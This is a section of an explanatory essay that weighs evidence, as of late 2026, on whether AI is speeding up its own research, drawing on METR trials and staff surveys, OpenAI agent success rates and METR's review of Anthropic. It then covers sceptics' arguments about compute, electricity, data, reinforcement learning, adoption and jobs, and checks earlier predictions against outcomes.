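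The slower loops matter even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, because their strength adds to its own. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates when the combined strength of the loops is greater than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own. Another 0.4 from extra compute and data would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate, but over years rather than months, because each round would have to wait for new chips and buildings.

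## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The loops in the previous section start only if AI speeds up AI research. In the first half of 2025, a randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason. The later evidence is much more striking than the trial but harder to check, because it comes mostly from companies' own records and their staff's accounts.

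### The trial that found a slowdown

METR ran its trial from February to June 2025 with 16 developers who had spent years working on large open-source projects. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes the design. Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, from fixing bugs to adding features. METR then randomly decided, for each job, whether the developer could use AI. Developers could choose any tool, and most picked Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

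The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent, but jobs took them 19 percent longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had sped them up by 20 percent.

Random assignment makes this stronger than most later evidence, because the developers couldn't save AI for the jobs that suited it. But there were only 16 developers, and they knew their code so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. METR (2025) also tried an AI agent on a few of the same jobs and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer who accepted such code still had work to do.

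Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study could not explain why the developers misjudged their speed. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, thought that programmers treat a model like a button that might solve the whole problem at once, and keep pressing it because that is more fun. The misjudgment is a problem for later research because much of it relies on asking people how much AI helps them.

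In August 2025 METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. It ran into a different problem, which was that some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that this was serious enough to make the data unreliable. It quotes one developer who compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Another admitted holding back jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case the trial ruled out AI for them.

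This makes the trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI saves no time on six of a developer's ten jobs and 90 percent of the time on the other four. If those four never enter the trial, it will measure no speedup. METR concluded that newer models did speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data showed, but the trial could not show by how much.

### What staff say about themselves

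Without a usable trial, researchers have asked people for estimates, which have risen quickly.

| Period | Who answered | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | People in METR's survey, looking back a year later | Their work was worth 1.3 times as much |
| November 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 times as productive (median) |
| March 2026 | The same METR survey | Their work was worth 2 times as much |
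| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff, with Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times as productive |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, with the best unreleased model | About 12 times as productive |

The survey is from METR (2026), the Opus 4.5 figure is from a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, and the last figure is from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People in METR's survey said that their speed had tripled but the value of their work had only doubled. METR had expected a gap of this kind.

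Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the fourfold figure very unlikely if taken literally. Anthropic would have to gain as much from AI as it would if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including while thinking and in meetings. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

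METR has been sceptical of Anthropic's figures in particular. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that the company had used in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR gave even less weight to the twelvefold estimate, because it came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

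### Eight times as much code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

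The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. In his example, a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on other work, such as planning experiments and discussing results, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If agents made coding eight times as fast, a day's work would take four and a half hours, and the researcher would finish about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding were instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many, by spending all eight hours on the other work.

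But the same assumptions also limit how much code anyone would need. Twice as many projects require only twice as much code, so Kwa had to explain the rest. At least three-quarters of the code may add nothing, because it is wordier or worse than before or serves ideas that fail. Code may also partly replace the other work, since a researcher who can easily test ten ideas doesn't have to think as hard about which one to test.

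Kwa showed that if each line is worth as much as it used to be, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. In a model where code and other work are equally important and can partly replace each other (the case where σ is 1 in the previous section), eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. These results depend heavily on the assumption about the value of each line, which may not hold given Anthropic's own warning about quantity and quality, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. The code count is compatible with either a large speed-up in research or less than a doubling.

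### OpenAI's records

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in autumn 2026. The first, dated 6 September, measured how much staff used coding agents. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 *agent-workdays*, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every human workday.

This figure measures effort rather than results, since an agent can spend a day on something useless. OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but it had far more compute by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

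OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, so a good deal of the work credited to agents was done jointly with people.

The second report, from 18 November, gave success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

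| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied widely by task. OpenAI put them at 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents successfully answered 72 percent of technical questions but completed only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

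A success rate of 46 percent saves less than 46 percent of a person's time, because someone has to explain each job and check the result. Ten three-hour jobs would take a person 30 hours. If an agent completes 46 percent of the work, about 16 hours remain. If explaining and checking take half an hour per job, the total is about 21 hours, and the person works 1.4 times as fast as before. The checking can't be skipped because, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out, work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

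OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them, which is far below twelvefold. This is still an opinion, but people probably answer more carefully when asked about losing colleagues than when asked how fast they feel.

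People still had most of the ideas. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the second report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One staff member had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

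### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

METR's benchmark horizon had reached 27 hours by November, yet OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of real tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam considers this gap evidence that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He concludes from OpenAI's data and comparable figures from inside Google that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that AI can reliably handle only far shorter pieces of it. He also says that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures in the same detail.

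OpenAI's four success rates are enough for a rough check. A curve of the type METR uses, fitted to the October figures, gives a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a little over two hours and 80 percent on tasks that take about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. On this estimate, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The 80 percent figures could be badly off because they are extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, they support Naam's claim that agents are dependable only for minutes at a time.

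Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR bases its horizons on people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, two hours at OpenAI could correspond to 10 to 40 hours on METR's scale. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as they came to trust the agents more, which would hide some of the improvement.

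Naam's argument is stronger against forecasts that extend the benchmark trend until AI does a researcher's whole job than against the claim that AI is already speeding up research. Agents that can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work may still save hours if a researcher runs several at once and someone checks their output.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could study the question more directly when Anthropic let its researchers examine the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and measures of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development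 Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's models have gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

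Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 estimate Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models.

METR then asked why progress had sped up, and Mowshowitz quotes its firm conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic did have more compute, but its compute had been growing before October 2025 as well, and steady growth would only have continued the old trend. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to the index, and compute grows tenfold every year. The index then gains ten points a year. To raise that gain to 19 points without any other improvement, compute would have to start growing almost eightyfold a year. METR had the company's records, and a change that large would be hard to miss in them.

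A wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours says in its summary of the study that these could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

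Most of this contribution came from AI helping people. Staff told METR that AI was not yet making the most important contributions to training on its own, though they saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. One researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Kwa's more optimistic models allow for this kind of substitution, in which experiments that take little effort replace some of the thinking.

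The study also bears on the previous section's argument about compute bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Evidence the public can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to black out anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say they relied on the removed material, but it accepts that readers have to trust its judgment more than they should.

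Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and defended the cuts. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable concern if the findings are right. But the cuts also prevent outsiders from checking whether AI caused the faster progress, which is the question where the hidden evidence matters most.

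Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. But a high figure would also trigger its promise to strengthen security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August it said the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for the share sale, that it has passed the threshold.

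### Is the doubling real?

Toby Ord argues that the benchmark scores support a smaller speed-up. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than the models before it, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, Anthropic's progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. The larger run is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company's total compute can grow steadily while it uses an unusually large share on one model.

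Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left in. METR said the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It had also repeated the calculation using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks and leaving out some models, and nearly every version gave about a twofold speed-up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced.

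These replies answer the charge that METR misread the graph, but they can't fully answer Ord. Several analyses of the same few models will all be affected by any peculiarity of those models, and outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence. Ord's 1.4 is within METR's range, so the disagreement is about the most likely value.

Comparing Anthropic's recent progress with its own past might also overstate the acceleration. It looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, and METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow start. Benchmarks can also overstate acceleration because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. But they can understate it too, since mathematics scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

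A more basic rival explanation is that spending and other inputs increased. Progress accelerated in 2024, before anyone had AI systems that were useful as researchers. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models arrived alongside much heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. An index can therefore start rising much faster because people found a better method and paid for it. METR's access to internal records makes this explanation less likely for 2026, but the public can't see the evidence that would separate the effect of AI from that of new methods.

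The effects of AI help are also hard to separate from those of spending, because companies have to buy the compute that AI agents run on. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. The resulting progress is due to both the AI and the spending. The feedback loop depends partly on whether better models make each dollar spent on agents more productive, and nobody has published a good measure of that.

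### What was happening in late 2025?

Anthropic's acceleration appears to have begun around October 2025, but AI probably wasn't the main cause at first. METR says that other causes "likely played a large role" in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. The 80 percent estimate applies to October 2026, not to the year before. The start date is also approximate, because the graph includes only a few models from those months.

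AI may plausibly have contributed something even then. The change came at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Code output at Anthropic was already rising, and heavy users of Opus 4.5 thought it had doubled their productivity that November, though the developers in METR's trial had been just as sure that AI was helping them when it was actually slowing them down.

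Autonomous research came later. At the start of 2026, Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from beginning to end. By August it was doing about a quarter, under human supervision. OpenAI saw a similar delay. Its median researcher made only modest use of agents at the beginning of the year, but the output a typical research staff member got from them rose 124-fold between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

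## Why do many researchers expect slower or uneven progress?

Some sceptics expect AI to improve more slowly, because developers will run short of chips, electricity or data, or because today's methods cannot produce certain abilities. Others accept that AI may keep improving quickly but expect its effects on work and daily life to take decades. If AI proved famous theorems while employment barely changed, that would count against the first view but be consistent with the second.

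### Chips and money

A shortage of computers could slow AI research, as an earlier section explained, but it could also limit the size of the models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If leading training runs needed 1 percent of the new supply today and both rates continued, they would need 64 percent in six years.

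The leading companies have avoided this limit so far by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, a combined share of 20 percent would grow to 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five.

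After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy. It expects progress to continue without such growth, because the stock of chips would grow for years even if spending stayed flat, and researchers would keep finding better methods.

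Construction times may cause a slowdown sooner. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but it waits about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years for a new data centre, and four to five years for a new chip factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* used figures from mid-2025 to estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computer cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

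The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The estimate started from OpenAI's spending on compute, which was then growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed growth of threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. But the longest delays in the estimate begin when a single company's investment reaches around $300 billion, several times what either company was spending in a year.

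### Electricity and text

AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, projects that data centres of all kinds could use 9–17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5 percent.

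Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* considered more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible by 2030. To get from 30 to 100 gigawatts in five years, capacity would have to grow by 27 percent a year. Chips also become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so total computing power would grow by about 80 percent a year, much less than its recent pace. If capacity instead doubled every year, it would reach about 960 gigawatts by late 2030, close to the entire generating capacity of the United States. Electricity supply could therefore support years of further growth, but probably not at the current rate through 2030.

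Developers may also run short of text. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers will use up between 2026 and 2032. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this shortage will arrive at about the same time as slower growth in compute. There was little sign of a shortage in 2026. OpenAI's perplexity figures, described earlier, show that its models improved quickly that year at predicting text, which they learn in the stage of training that needs the most text.

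Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, found that growth in compute, data, hardware and energy could continue until 2030. It listed a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method made reasoning models possible and needs little new human text. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argued that companies could not achieve such rapid gains from it as cheaply again.

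Ord used graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. When the model had 100 times as much compute to answer each question, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 percent. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as far. Going from 20 to 80 percent would therefore take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

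Companies could make such increases because they had started from almost nothing. In the table, pretraining takes 100 units, and reinforcement learning starts at 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Total cost | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

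Each row brings roughly the same improvement, but the first two steps cost little and the last two are very expensive. Ord thought xAI had already reached the third row with its Grok 4 model and that its rivals were not far behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out. After that, companies would have to improve models by letting them think for longer, which costs more every time someone uses one.

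Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that a few points on OpenAI's graphs were weak evidence for a general rule. A newer training method had improved more than twice as fast with added compute, although in much smaller experiments. The reply also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. Between April and December 2025, for example, the cost of scoring about 27 percent on the FrontierMath problems fell by about two-thirds. A task that is too expensive for a new model may therefore be affordable a year or two later.

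Overall progress did not slow in 2026 on either Epoch's capability index or METR's time horizon. This doesn't show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning, because the companies publish too little about how much of it they use. But OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that he was wrong, or at least premature, to write that gains from larger pretraining runs had stalled.

### What models still can't do

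More compute may not help with an ability that current systems lack altogether. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in August 2026, compared working with AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The numbers inside a model normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from its work as an employee does. Bostrom considered this a serious gap, although he thought AI was showing the first signs of recursive self-improvement.

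Software that saves notes fills part of the gap, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much it can help within a session. Notes help less with skills that people learn through practice and can't easily write down. A new employee can read that a client dislikes long reports, but needs experience to judge what to leave out.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index. The result fits Bostrom's description, though a model can fall short for reasons other than memory.

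Models' visual perception is also uneven. In November 2026, Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The best models still answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, so the problem is now mostly reliability.

Skill in the physical world is a larger gap. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that a system trained mainly on text cannot gain a proper understanding of that world. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues, in its chapter on robots and other AI with bodies, that text leaves out much of what everyone takes for granted and that a system that only watches videos does not learn how to act. Videos can show that glasses often break after they fall, but a robot can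 drop one to test whether the fall was the cause.

According to the chapter, a body is one way to learn about causes but not the only way, and there is no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level skills. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the stronger claim that a system without a body cannot reason well. If robots lag behind, AGI would arrive later under definitions that include manual work, but a feedback loop in software would be much less affected.

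Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the idea that machines are catching up with people. They argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing" (quoted in The Week), because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Krakauer's finding that one common factor explains most differences between models is compatible with this view, because it compares models only with one another. Riemer and Peter's argument is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but not slow progress.

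### The AAAI survey

The same AAAI report, published in March 2025, included a survey of AI researchers. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered those on reasoning and 31 percent those on AI with physical bodies, so the 76 percent figure may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people. Academics may judge the field more independently than company staff, but they usually see new methods later.

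About 62 percent of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be *symbolic*. Symbolic methods apply explicit rules, as a logic program does.

AI reasoning has improved greatly since then, as METR's time horizon and the ARC-AGI-2 scores show. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports the respondents who wanted a combination of methods, because a language model did much of the work of finding it and a symbolic program checked every step.

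The survey question remains unsettled because "current approaches" could mean several things. If it meant only making the models of early 2025 larger, the majority may well have been right. If it included reinforcement learning and harnesses, both of which already existed, the majority's doubts look weaker now, though the problem of getting models to retain what they learn remains unsolved.

Opinion was still divided in spring 2026. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted much larger gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* also reports that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end. Over the next six months, Pachocki's forecast was more accurate than the dead-end view, as ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

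### Why growth often follows an S-shaped curve

Many sceptics expect AI progress to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then levelling off. New products often spread this way because users introduce them to others, so growth speeds up as the number of users rises and slows down once most potential users have the product. A technical method can follow the same pattern if its developers make the easiest improvements first and then approach a limit.

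The simplest S-shaped curve adds a ceiling, L, to the equation for exponential growth:

**dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)**

While x is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When x reaches half of L, the percentage growth rate has halved. The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and have the same k, which makes the exponential one double every year.

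| Years elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years, the three are still close enough for ordinary measurement error to hide the difference. An S-shaped curve falls a factor of two behind the exponential only when it is about halfway to its ceiling. METR's horizons for recent models are uncertain by about a factor of two or more, so a single model's horizon could not reveal a ceiling much before that halfway point. A long series of models would show the bend sooner, but forecasters can't work out from early data how high the ceiling is.

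A technology can also keep improving after one method levels off, if another method takes over. In Epoch's figures, AI chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Reasoning models likewise gave AI a new source of progress in 2024. Ord thinks the straight lines in OpenAI's graphs are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Even if he is right, AI progress would slow only if nothing replaced reinforcement learning in time.

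### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but gradually. Their argument does not depend on AI reaching a ceiling. They divide the process into invention, product development and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Slides by Narayanan in *AI as Normal Technology* split diffusion into two stages, making four in all.

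| Stage | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | The work of making a model useful and reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Laws, institutions and the need for many people to change together |

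A better model can speed up the first stage without affecting the last. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument.

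They also distinguish access to AI from actual use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but the next 100 million apparently took another year. Growth fell from about 50 million new users a month to about 8 million, as one would expect once the most curious people had tried it.

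Adoption has been much faster in some fields since then. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged help from AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are better evidence of use than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, and they weaken the claim that adoption is always slow. But mathematicians and programmers can often start using a new tool without waiting for their institutions to change.

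Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to remove the obstacles outside AI systems, such as regulation. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Jobs and output in 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy by June 2026, but young people in occupations whose tasks AI can do were falling behind. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second,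 compared with 15 percent a year earlier.

Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the work. Employment rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice, which models lack because they don't keep learning on the job.

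Iscenko and Millet (2026) had called the diagnosis in an earlier version of these findings flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer one rival explanation, high interest rates, by noting that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They also found the gap when they excluded technology companies. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely, and national surveys show a smaller difference.

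Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. In November, a Statistics Canada study reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

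AI's direct share of output is still small. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion, equivalent to less than 0.2 percent of US GDP. Revenue is an imperfect measure because customers may gain more or less than they pay.

These results fit the view that AI is a normal technology better than the view that it has already transformed the economy. They do not show that its effects will stay gradual, because a fast change can also look gradual at first.

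Slow adoption would mainly delay AI's effects, but it could also slow the development of AI itself. Companies need revenue or investors to pay for larger training runs, and Epoch AI expects investors to check the returns at each step before financing the next. If customers are slow to find uses for better models, developers may be unable to pay for the compute that has driven much of their progress.

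## Did the predictions for 2025 come true, then or in 2026?

Hardly anyone who published a detailed forecast expected a singularity in 2025. The best-known prediction for that year came from Elon Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 and later moved the date. More modest forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Sam Altman predicted that 2026 would bring AI systems capable of new insights, and this came true in mathematics. But by then, both he and Musk were saying that the singularity had already begun.

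### What people predicted for 2025

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. He said it would surpass all humans within five years. The South Korean newspaper *Maeil Business* (2024) reported that he made the forecast conditional on there being enough electricity and chips. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive "by the end of this year" and would definitely arrive by 2027, according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026). In 21 months, his date for AI smarter than any individual human had slipped by one or two years, while his date for AI smarter than all of humanity combined had slipped only from about 2029 to 2030.

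Altman's statements were harder to interpret. When an interviewer asked in November 2024 what he was excited about for 2025, he answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about having a child. Many people took "AGI" as a forecast, though it may have been a joke. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". He also wrote that month that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce, a prediction specific enough to check.

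In February 2025, Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (Fortune, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune also noted that many researchers considered such claims marketing, and that the claims helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" followed in June. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He added that the world was so far much less weird than one might have expected. He called the use of AI to help build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and acknowledged that this differed from a system rewriting its own code without people. He could therefore say that a takeoff had started without claiming that AI had already surpassed people.

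| When | Who | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Missed; Musk moved the date |
| January 2025 | Altman | First agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Partly true, mostly in programming |
| Early 2025 | Amodei | AGI could arrive as early as 2026 | Disputed, and he gave only an earliest date |
| June 2025 | Altman | Systems in 2026 that find new insights | True, most clearly in mathematics |
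| June 2025 | Altman | Robots in 2027 that may do real-world tasks | Not yet due |

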